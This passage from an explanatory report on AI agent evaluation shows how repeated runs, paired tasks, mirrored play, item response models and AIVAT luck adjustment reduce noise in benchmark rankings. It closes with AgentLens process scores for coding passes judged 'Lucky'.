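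Published margins of error often cover only part of the uncertainty. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, reports standard deviations across three repeats and states that these leave out uncertainty from the choice of applications. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 26 engineering tasks three times, and the margin of error was narrower when the researchers resampled only the runs than when they also resampled the tasks.

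Even a careful test with several runs per task can fail to show which of the leading models is better. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 software tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Choosing tasks carefully does not remove the need for more of them. *cua-speedrun* selects 50 desktop tasks from a set of 295 so that agents' results on the small set resemble their results on the full one. It tests this by repeating the selection without one agent's data and then predicting that agent's full score. The average error was 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for random selections that balanced easy and hard tasks. But the error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51, so the good result at 50 looks partly like luck. At best, such a selection reproduces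 the score on the full 295 tasks, which are only a sample of what people do on a computer.

Adding tasks also helps less if they closely resemble those already in the test. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the original SWE-bench, which drew on twelve Python projects. An agent that struggles with one project may fail many of its tasks for the same reason, so 500 tasks can provide less information than 500 independent ones. For a claim about coding in general, tasks from new projects would reduce the uncertainty more than extra tasks from the same twelve.

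## Comparing agents on easy and hard tasks

Using more tasks makes it less likely that one agent gets an easier set by chance, but evaluators can also arrange the comparison so that easy tasks help both agents equally. They can give both agents the same tasks or, in a card game, have each agent play both sides of the same deal. If the agents have already attempted different tasks, evaluators can use a statistical model to estimate how hard each task was and adjust for it.

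### The same tasks for both agents

When agents A and B attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract B's result from A's on each one. The variance of these differences is:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive if the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. It is zero if their results are unrelated, as they would be if each agent had its own random set of tasks. A positive covariance reduces the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores.

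With one run per task, the variance of the per-task difference in scores is *a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)², where *a* is the share of tasks that only A solved and *b* is the share that only B solved. Suppose A solved 52 of 100 tasks and B solved 50. If A alone solved 26 tasks and B alone solved 24, the standard error of the gap is 7.1 points, the same as if the agents had run on separate sets of tasks. If A alone solved 6 and B alone solved 4, it is 3.2 points. A 2-point lead could easily be due to chance in both cases, but a test like the second could detect a much smaller difference in capability.

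Wang made this comparison for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. The paired variance was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a single agent's results. So, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a gap is about the same as that of one score. For two agents near 50% on 100 tasks, that is 5 points instead of 7.1, so a lead has to reach about 10 points instead of 14.

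Averaging over repeated runs reduces the figure further. For typical models on HumanEval's 164 problems, the smallest statistically significant differences are:

| | One run per problem | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Without pairing | 11 points | 8 points |
| With pairing | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone helps modestly, but combining them helps much more, because pairing removes most of the task-draw variation and averaging removes the run-to-run variation. In another example, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between them had a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7 with one attempt per task and 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions of each model.

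### Why run-to-run variation dominates in pairs

Wang found that in paired comparisons, repeated runs usually cause more variation than the choice of tasks. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from repeated runs. In the results for single agents, by contrast, differences between tasks often made up half or more of the variance.

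The two findings concern different quantities. Suppose two agents both solve the same half of the tasks 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. Each agent's variance is about 0.12 between tasks and 0.13 between runs. Subtracting one agent's results from the other's removes the between-task variance, because the agents have the same success rate on every task. The run-to-run variances are independent, so they add up to about 0.26. With 100 tasks and 25 runs per task, each agent's score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, but the gap between them has a standard error of 1.0. If each agent had its own 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be 5.1.

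Real models behave somewhat like this example. Wang found that a model's success rates on individual questions roughly follow a particular U-shaped curve, with many questions near 0% or 100%. On that curve, exactly half the variance is between questions and half is between runs. Pairing two such models cancels the variance between questions and doubles the variance between runs, which brings the total back to *p*(1 − *p*) and explains the rule of thumb.

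Wang attributes the pattern to the similarity of current models, which developers train on similar data with similar methods. The pattern may not hold when agents have different strengths or give very consistent results. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 made task-draw variation the larger part of the total variation, although the total barely changed. Similarly, when an agent is as consistent as GPT-6 Astra was on desktop tasks, there is little run-to-run variation to average away. The evidence on agents is also more limited, because the public SWE-bench results that Wang used contain only one attempt per task.

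Pairing cannot correct for tasks that happen to suit one agent. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing security flaws in software. They published 100 tasks and kept 150 private. Gemini 4 Argon led on the public tasks, 0.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but trailed it by 3.8 points on the private ones. Every agent attempted every task, so none had an easier set, but the choice of tasks still changed the leader. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed on all four attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. More attempts would reduce both numbers, but probably not to zero.

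### The same deal from both sides

A single deal between two card players is unfair because one of them gets the better hand. *Mirrored play* fixes this by having them play the deal again with their positions swapped. Duplicate bridge similarly gives different pairs of players identical hands.

Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, measured how much shuffles and dice rolls affect who wins in 15 tabletop games. The players were programs that choose a move by simulating many partly random continuations. For each game, the researchers picked 200 seeds and ran 1,000 matches with each. The seed fixed every shuffle and dice roll, while the players' own random choices varied. The researchers compared the first player's win rate across seeds.

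If the seed made no difference, only about 1% of those win rates would fall outside a range that the researchers calculated from chance alone. In Connect 4, which has no shuffles or dice, 2% fell outside it. In poker, 95% did, and the first player's win rate ranged from 0% with some seeds to 100% with others.

These win rates determine how much mirrored play helps. Suppose two identical players meet, and the first to act wins a particular deal with probability *p*. The variance per game over a mirrored pair is *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.5, the variance is 0.25, the same as for two unrelated games between evenly matched players. If *p* is 1, the variance is zero, because each player is certain to win once. A deal that gives one side a 70% chance only reduces the variance to 0.21, so mirroring helps much only when a deal is very one-sided.

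| Game | Spread in first player's win rate across seeds, without the most extreme 5% | Variance per game, ordinary play | Variance per game, mirrored play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 99 points | 0.249 | 0.113 |
| Love Letter | 87 points | 0.250 | 0.218 |
| Sushi Go | 67 points | 0.249 | 0.204 |
| Can't Stop | 37 points | 0.248 | 0.237 |
| Dominion | 27 points | 0.249 | 0.243 |
| Dots and Boxes | 6 points | 0.247 | 0.247 |

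In poker, mirroring reduces uncertainty as much as playing 2.2 times as many games. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for a win rate over 1,000 games narrows from about 6.2 percentage points wide to 4.2, although the paper gives 3.5. In the other games, mirroring reduced the variance by 18% at most. The poker result depends on the game's format. Each player started with 50 chips and the larger forced bet was 10, so a game lasted only a few hands and often just one.

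Mirrored play does not remove luck in the players' own choices, and methods that adjust poker scores for luck can reduce the noise further.

### Stronger players, luckier deals

Goodman and colleagues repeated the experiment with players of different strengths. The weakest moved at random, and the others had 2, 10, 50 or 250 milliseconds to think about each decision. Both sides always had the same strength. In most games, the seed mattered more as the players improved.

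A strong player wins with a good hand that a weak player would often waste. For example, in Catan, a board game about building settlements, the seed had no measurable effect when all three players moved at random. When the players were programs trained for the game, the first player won from 4% to 56% of the time depending on the seed, even with the most extreme 5% of seeds excluded. The board layout had more influence than the dice, perhaps because players can see the board from the start and plan around it.

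Hearts was the main exception. The seed affected its results, but the effect showed little sign of growing with skill, and the researchers could not explain why. In poker, results on individual deals did not always rise or fall steadily with skill. For 16% of the seeds, the first player did significantly better or worse at a middle level of skill than at the levels on either side. Chance alone would produce this for about 2%.

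If the pattern extends to AI agents, contests between well-matched agents will depend more on the deal as the agents get stronger, and mirrored play will become more useful. The two sides in the study were always equal, so it doesn't show that luck matters more when one player is better than the other. Goodman and colleagues expect chance to narrow the gap between unequal players, but they have not tested this. Their players were search programs, which may not use good luck in the same way as agents built on language models.

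Most agent benchmarks have no opponent, so there are no positions to swap. Evaluators can still give every agent the same seed for anything random in the environment, such as the records in a database or the requests of a simulated customer. Goodman and colleagues stress that the environment and the players need separate seeds, because otherwise one extra random choice by a player could change every later shuffle. They checked their setup by fixing all the seeds and confirming that several games played out identically. A language model may fail that check even at temperature 0, but evaluators could test the environment alone by replaying a recorded list of actions.

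### When agents have attempted different tasks

Many leaderboards are incomplete because full evaluations are expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard combines nine benchmarks and 54 models, but only nine models appear on every benchmark. If each model's score is an average over the tasks it attempted, models with easier tasks will look better. The effect can be large. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, task difficulty varied 2.6 times as much as agent ability.

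*Item response models*, which come from educational testing, estimate ability and difficulty together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that an agent solves a task is:

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* is the agent's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

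Suppose agent A has attempted only easy tasks and agent B only hard ones, but agent C has attempted both:

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | – |
| B | – | 50% |
| C | 88% | 27% |

B is more capable than A, although A's raw score is much higher. If C's ability is set at 0, its 88% on the easy tasks implies a difficulty of about −2, and its 27% on the hard tasks implies a difficulty of about 1. A solved 73% of the easy tasks, so its ability is about −1. B solved 50% of the hard tasks, so its ability is about 1. The model predicts that B would solve 95% of the easy tasks and A only 12% of the hard ones.

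Without C, an evaluator could not tell whether B faced hard tasks or was a weak agent. An evaluator also cannot use a task's failure rate as its difficulty, because, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out, that rate also depends on the ability of whoever attempted the task. On real leaderboards, many agents attempt overlapping sets of tasks, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

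The adjustment matters only when the data are incomplete. On CWE-bench, where every agent made four attempts at every task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the Rasch model ranked the agents in the same order as their raw scores did. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated the effect of missing results. In one simulation, eight imaginary security products faced six types of attack, but only two-thirds of the combinations had results, and some products had faced mostly easy attacks. The raw averages had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while an item response model recovered that order exactly. This is close to a best case, because Kang generated and analysed the data with the same kind of model.

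### Item response models on agent leaderboards

The first obstacle with real agents is that the same combination of model and scaffold rarely appears on two leaderboards. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent's ability as the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's. A model that appears on two leaderboards can then link them even if it uses a different scaffold on each. The paper applies this method to four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests whether agents can make software faster.

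The researchers tested the method by hiding all the results of some agents and predicting them from the results of other agents that used the same model or scaffold. They measured accuracy with the *AUC*, the chance that the method gives a random success a higher predicted probability of success than a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5. The method scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A simple prediction from each task's average success rate alone scored 0.852 and 0.839, so most of the accuracy came from knowing which tasks were hard.

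The estimates can also make testing cheaper. A full run of SWE-bench Verified typically costs $350 to $500. Ge and colleagues predicted the abilities of 30 held-out agents before any testing, and the predictions were about as accurate as estimates from ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting with a prediction no longer helped.

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, then replaced every task's difficulty with the same number. The AUC was still 0.715, because the model separated strong agents from weak ones. A model can therefore have a respectable AUC even when its task difficulties carry no information, and that AUC is little evidence of whether the model can rank two closely matched agents.

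In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) ranked AI models using 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated each AI model's ability with a larger item response model, which allowed for unusually good results with a particular scaffold or on a particular benchmark. These adjusted abilities put about 89% of pairs of AI models in the same order as four benchmarks left out of the estimates, compared with about 73% for raw averages.

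This is the best evidence here that adjustment helps with real agents, but it comes from small samples. Each of the four outside benchmarks had only 6 to 20 models in common with the leaderboard, and the two methods' margins of error overlapped on every one. Adjusting for difficulty removes a bias, but it can't make up for having too few runs. The data cost more than $47,000 to collect, yet many neighbouring models were still about equally likely to belong in either order.

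### Does a good scaffold help every model?

Ge and colleagues assume that ability is the sum of a model part and a scaffold part, so a better scaffold helps every model equally and never changes their order. Without making this assumption, Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings of the same models agree under two scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from near 0 to 0.58.

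Both results can be right. Large differences between strong and weak agents, and between easy and hard tasks, account for most successes and failures, so a simple sum can predict them well. It can still rank two similar models incorrectly if one works better with a particular scaffold. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption may become less accurate as developers train models and scaffolds together.

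Ranking complete agents, meaning combinations of model and scaffold, is safer than ranking models alone. Hardy and colleagues measured the *reliability* of each ranking, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a ranking that would hold up under a new test. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, because more tasks with the same scaffolds don't show how a model would perform with other scaffolds.

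### Where the estimates can go wrong

A task's fitted difficulty reflects everything that makes agents fail on it. Krsteski and Meyer note that a task can look hard because it is impossible or its grader is too strict, and can look easy because agents saw it in training. If one agent drew several broken tasks, the statistical model would count them as hard when estimating that agent's ability. That is reasonable for comparing agents, but the difficulty figures would mislead anyone who wanted to know which skills the agents lack.

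Noise is another problem. Krsteski and Meyer's data averaged only 1.2 attempts by each agent at each task. Wang doubts that item response models can reveal much about individual questions when run-to-run variation is high, and cites earlier work in which they performed poorly on language models. Ability is especially hard to estimate for agents at the extremes. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* analysis, 22 of 192 entries had the same result on every task they attempted, so the Rasch model could not produce finite ability estimates for them. Analysts can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are rare, but the estimate then depends partly on that assumption.

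The Rasch model also gives each agent a single ability for all tasks. On CWE-bench, the leading agent changed with the programming language and the type of flaw. If two agents have different strengths, their estimated ranking will depend on the mix of tasks in the data, just as a ranking by raw average does.

ForecastBench, which tests predictions of real events, adjusts scores for question difficulty because its questions keep changing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks its results, says the benchmark adds new questions on a rolling basis. Forecasters receive a penalty for each question, equal to the squared difference between their forecast and the outcome. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the benchmark subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from this penalty and adds back the average difficulty. Suppose the average is 0.20.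 If one forecaster has a penalty of 0.20 on a question with a difficulty of 0.30, and another has a penalty of 0.10 on a question with a difficulty of 0.05, their adjusted penalties are 0.10 and 0.25, which puts the first forecaster ahead.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects to using this adjustment to compare people with AI. Its expert forecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and AI systems are now answering entirely different ones. Good Judgment has an interest in how its forecasters rank, but the objection is sound because the comparison depends on the difficulty estimates, and there are no shared questions to check the result against.

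### What makes game trials comparable

Games make fair comparison easier in four ways, and agent benchmarks have some of the same advantages:

| Feature of games | Why it helps | Agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every result measures the same thing | Possible with isolated software environments, fixed limits and a consistent grader, but not with live websites |
| Repeatable seeds | Players can face the same chance events | Evaluators can restore the same starting state, but usually can't reproduce a model's output |
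| Cheap repeats | Luck averages out | Affordable for some agents only |
| Common opponents | Results link players who never met | Tasks can play this role if enough agents attempt the same ones |

CWE-bench comes close to having fixed rules. Each attempt runs in its own isolated environment with a one-hour limit and no internet access beyond the connection to the model. The grader always gives the same verdict on the same finished code.

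Cost is the biggest difference between the tabletop study and agent trials. The study used 200,000 games for each title. An attempt on CWE-bench costs an average of $0.04 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $3.87 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 200,000 attempts (1,000 at each of 200 tasks) would cost about $8,000 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $774,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

Unlike human opponents, tasks don't improve with practice, so if every agent gets better, their scores on a fixed set of tasks go up. This advantage disappears if the tasks or their solutions end up in training data, because agents can then score higher without being more capable. Private tasks, such as the 150 in CWE-bench, reduce that risk.

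## Finding luck inside a single trial

Repeated runs, shared tasks and mirrored play reduce the effect of luck by adding trials or making them fairer. Researchers can also look for luck in the record of a single trial. In poker, they can estimate how much the cards helped each player and subtract that from the result. In coding, they have tried to identify passing solutions that an agent reached through a poor process.

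### Subtracting luck from a poker hand

A *luck-adjusted score* is a result minus the estimated effect of chance events. Poker researchers usually calculate it with the action-informed value assessment tool. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) introduced this tool for matches too short to average out the luck of the cards.

The method needs a record of the hand, the probability of every chance event, and a *value function*, which estimates how much a player will win on average from any position. The chance events include the cards and the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Players' choices count because good poker players deliberately vary their play. For example, a program might call a certain bet 40% of the time and fold otherwise.

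For each chance event, the evaluator:

1. estimates the value of the position after every possible outcome;
2. averages those values, weighted by their probabilities;
3. subtracts the average from the value after the outcome that occurred, which gives the luck in that event;
4. subtracts the luck from the final result.

Suppose an agent is playing poker against a program whose strategy the evaluator knows. Each has put 10 big blinds into the pot, and one card is still to come. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets and the usual unit for poker results. The program is ahead, but 11 of the 44 unseen cards would give the agent the better hand. If one of those 11 cards comes, the agent bets 20 and the program calls 40% of the time. The agent then wins 30 after a call and 10 after a fold, an average of 18. If any other card comes, the agent gives up and loses 10.

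Before the card comes, the agent's position is worth 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × (−10) = −3. Suppose a helpful card comes and the program calls, so the agent wins 30. The card raised the value from −3 to 18, a gain of 21 from luck. The call raised it from 18 to 30, a further gain of 12 from luck. The luck-adjusted result is 30 − 21 − 12 = −3.

| What happens | Probability | Actual result | Luck of the card | Luck of the program's choice | Luck-adjusted result |
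|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful card, program calls | 10% | +30 | +21 | +12 | −3 |
| Helpful card, program folds | 15% | +10 | +21 | −8 | −3 |
| Other card, agent gives up | 75% | −10 | −7 | – | −3 |

The luck-adjusted result is −3 every time, which is also the average of the actual results. One hand is therefore enough to find that average, which would otherwise take many hands because the actual results have a standard deviation of 13.1.

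Real value functions contain errors. Suppose this one gives the position after a helpful card a value of 10 instead of 18. The average before the card is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5, so a helpful card counts as 15 points of luck and any other card as −5. The luck-adjusted result becomes 3 after a helpful card and −5 after any other. Their average is still correct, at 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−5) = −3, and their standard deviation is only 3.5.

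The mistake cancels out because the luck in the card averages zero: 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × (−5) = 0. Step 3 subtracts a quantity's average from the quantity itself, so the result averages zero whatever the values are, as long as the probabilities are right. Burch and colleagues proved this for the full method. A poor value function leaves more noise in the score but doesn't bias it toward either player, and players can't raise their expected score by adapting their play to the formula.

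The full method also accounts for hidden cards. Suppose the agent calls a bet and loses to a pair of aces. It couldn't see the aces, so it would have made the same call against any other hand that the program would have bet in the same way. An evaluator who knows the program's strategy can identify those hands and average the result over them, weighted by likelihood. The agent's score then depends much less on which hand the program happened to hold.

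The luck-adjusted score still includes run-to-run variation from the agent's own random choices. Evaluators rarely know how likely a language model was to choose each action, so they can't correct for this variation.

### Language models at the poker table

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test language models in two-player No Limit Texas Hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. GTO Wizard AI had beaten the 2018 computer poker champion by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. For comparison, a strong professional wins about 5, and an agent that always folded when it couldn't check lost about 65.

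The table gives the six best luck-adjusted results, in big blinds per hundred hands.

| Model | Actual result | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error of adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
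| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 | 3.9 |

Two of the models finished with more chips than the much stronger poker program they played. GPT-5.4 gained 23.5 big blinds per hundred hands from the hands the program held, 9.6 from the other cards and 13.8 from the program's random choices. Without that luck, it would have lost 17.8. GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning had the best luck-adjusted result but would have ranked only sixth on chips.

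Even after the adjustment, 5,000 hands are too few to rank the top five models. First and fifth place are 6.2 big blinds apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 6.0. Their 95% intervals overlap heavily, at about −22 to −10 for first place and −32 to −12 for fifth. These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its main results table can mislead because the margins of error are one standard error for some models and about two for others.

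In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same opponent two months later. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands (standard error 2.5), a result not clearly better than GPT-5.3's. It lost only 5.7 when software described each situation and supplied advice from a library written by poker experts. A program that followed the library's rules without a language model lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 on its own. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results are weak evidence about the best current agents.

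A luck-adjusted score also describes performance against only one opponent. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an unbeatable strategy but doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits. Provost and colleagues compare this with rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who chooses at random but would lose every time to an observant opponent. The benchmark therefore misses some weaknesses, and the researchers suspect that language models are predictable enough for a good player to exploit.

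GTO Wizard sells poker training tools built around the program that the language models play against in the benchmark, so it benefits from results that show the program far ahead. It also calculates the luck adjustments. Outside researchers can see the totals but can't recalculate the adjustments from the program's strategy, because the program is proprietary. This conflict of interest affects comparisons between language models less, because they all face the same opponent.

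### Tenfold, thirtyfold or seventyfold?

The number of hands needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. In a test with poker programs, Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation by 68%, to 32% of its original value. Since 0.32² is about 0.10, an evaluator would need about a tenth as many hands. The tenfold figure appears in the first version of their paper, *AIVAT* (2016), and Provost and colleagues quote it for their own benchmark.

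The value function in that test came from heavily simplified poker and did not distinguish between most card situations. Burch and colleagues got better results with values from DeepStack, a stronger program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. They report that the standard deviation fell by 85%, which means 44 times fewer hands are needed for the same precision. The published margins of error suggest a smaller saving of about thirtyfold, since DeepStack's overall win rate was 49.2 ± 22.0 big blinds per hundred hands before adjustment and 48.6 ± 4.0 after. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also attributes DeepStack's larger reduction to better value estimates.

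The adjustment made results against individual players informative. Against one professional who completed 3,000 hands, DeepStack's actual result was −8.7 ± 75.3, which is too noisy to show who played better. The luck-adjusted result was 41.1 ± 13.8, a clear win for DeepStack.

The method also works when the outcome is either a win or a loss. DeepStack played 28 short tournaments, each lasting until one player had all the chips, and won 14 of them. Its estimated chance of winning was 50% ± 20 points from the results alone and 59% ± 1.8 points after adjustment. The researchers valued each position by the player's share of the chips, which is a good estimate of the chance of winning a two-player tournament.

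*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) studied 71,439 hands that 15 language-model agents had played against GTO Wizard's program. Luck adjustment reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, with a range of 24 to 86. This factor can be compared directly with the tenfold and thirtyfold savings, because all three describe how many fewer hands give the same margin of error. It suggests that GTO Wizard's claim of a tenfold saving is too low.

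The paper's headline figure of 74 measures how much sooner an evaluator can stop. An evaluator who checks an ordinary 95% interval after every hand, and stops as soon as it excludes zero, has many more chances of a false finding. In a simulation with no real effect, this produced one 61% of the time. A *confidence sequence* is a wider interval that allows for repeated checks. Li and colleagues measured how many hands it took for its margin to shrink to one big blind per hand, and found that it took 74 times as many with actual results as with luck-adjusted ones.

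That ratio probably exaggerates the saving. It is based on a type of confidence sequence that is reliable only with enough data. The method should produce false findings at most 5% of the time, but in the researchers' checks it did so 12.4% of the time with luck-adjusted results and about 1.8% with actual results. The luck-adjusted trials therefore tended to stop too early, and the others later than necessary. The target was also coarse. It was one big blind per hand, or 100 per hundred hands, while the five best models in the benchmark were only 6.2 big blinds per hundred hands apart.

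With a stricter type of confidence sequence, the saving was just 1.37-fold. This type's guarantee holds for any number of hands, but it must allow for the largest possible result in a single hand, 200 big blinds. Its margin after *t* hands is therefore at least 4 × 200 × ln(40)/*t*. Narrowing the margin to one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, however little the results vary. Luck adjustment can't lower that minimum because it only reduces the variation in the results.

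All these savings depend on choosing the value function before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed what can happen when it is chosen afterward, using 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played against professionals. Pluribus lost chips overall but was ahead after a proper luck adjustment. Kim and Sandholm then searched for value functions that would produce a chosen result, and found one that made Pluribus a winner with a t-statistic of 93 and another that made it a loser with a t-statistic of −95.

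The proof doesn't cover this case, because the values now depend on the cards dealt. An evaluator can still improve the value function during a trial, as Li and colleagues do, if each hand affects only the adjustments for later hands. Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates could cut the number of hands needed by up to another 43%, though this weighting can introduce bias.

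### Coding solutions that look lucky

Coding agents also leave detailed records, but their tasks have no explicit chance events like the deal of a card. *AgentLens*, a framework from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, instead grades how an agent reached its answer. The researchers collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all with the same scaffold. At least five runs passed on 47 of the tasks, which was enough to build a reference. Those tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

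The software first labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. The label depends on context, so reading a file usually counts as exploring before the agent has edited it and as checking afterwards. On a sample of 192 steps, these labels matched the consensus of five people and two language models 94% of the time. The software then merges five passing runs of the task into a map of routes that worked, leaving out the run it is about to grade. Finally, it compares the run with the map and awards up to 100 points:

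| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Covering the steps of the closest known route | 25 |
| Moving forward without backtracking or blind retries | 25 |
| Including each kind of step found in the reference | 18 |
| Doing the kinds of step in a similar order | 12 |
| Matching particular steps in roughly the right order | 10 |
| Passing the task's tests | 10 |

For the second item, the software divides the number of forward moves by the total of forward and backward moves. It then multiplies the result by the share of moves that were not blind retries. In one example, a run makes 12 moves from step to step, including 6 forward, 2 backward and 4 blind retries. The run scores 6/8 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.5, which earns 12.5 of the 25 points.

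A passing run is "Ideal" if it scores 70 points or more, "Solid" if it scores from 47 up to 70, and "Lucky" if it scores below 47. The researchers chose 70 as a convention. They based the cut-off of 47 on 278 earlier runs on ten tasks, in which a score of 46.4 best separated passes from failures. Those runs were scored with a different formula, which weighted the parts differently and gave no points for passing, but the researchers rounded 46.4 up to 47 and applied it to the new score. Every pass earns 10 points automatically, so a pass counts as Lucky if it gets fewer than 37 of the other 90.

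By this standard, 122 of the 1,136 passes (10.7%) were Lucky. The share varied widely between models:

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process score | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
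| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Every model changes rank. GPT-4o rises five places because this process score averages only passing runs, so GPT-4o's many failures don't count. It has the same rank on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, so an easier set of solved tasks doesn't seem to explain the rise. GPT-4o ranks fourth when failed runs are also counted.

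### Is an untidy pass a lucky one?

For measuring capability, a pass is lucky if the agent would usually fail the same task. A process score can't directly measure how often the agent would fail. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five runs, and its passing run may look orderly. Another agent may search the code haphazardly every time and still solve the task in 95% of its runs.

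Several of the Lucky passes in *AgentLens* don't look like chance. In one, GPT-4.1 used 100 steps and 2.6 million tokens on a one-line fix to the web framework Django. It found the right file by step 2, made the edit by step 6 and ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43. It then spent another 57 steps reading directories, which wasted money but didn't make the fix any luckier.

Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, produced 17 of the 19 Lucky passes that the researchers class as minimal and unverified, meaning that the agent made a correct edit within eight steps and stopped without testing it. Six of those 17 were on a single scikit-learn task. Skipping the tests is risky, but a model that solves the same task six times by the same short route probably knows how to solve it.

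The researchers sorted the 122 Lucky passes into five types:

| Type | Passes |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Short fix with no testing | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 |

The researchers acknowledge that valid but unusual solutions score badly partly because the maps contain too few routes. Leaving out these solutions lowers the Lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4%. The share also depends on the choice of reference runs. It was 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt the maps from other passing runs, excluding runs by the model being graded.

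When an incomplete fix passes, the problem is with the tests more than with luck. An agent that submitted the same fix on every run would pass each time and look reliable.

One task, from the Python library Requests, accounts for 16 of the Lucky passes, and these may not be due to luck on the agent's part. According to the paper's case studies, GPT-4.1 passed it without making any edit, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing a script to reproduce the bug but without changing the library's code. Code with an unfixed bug should still fail the test, so either the records are missing an edit or the grader is faulty.

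Repeated runs could test the label properly. For each pass, an evaluator would count how many of the same model's other runs on that task also passed. If Lucky passes depend on chance, those other runs should fail more often than the other runs for Ideal passes on tasks of similar difficulty. The published data average almost five runs per model and task, which is enough for a first attempt.

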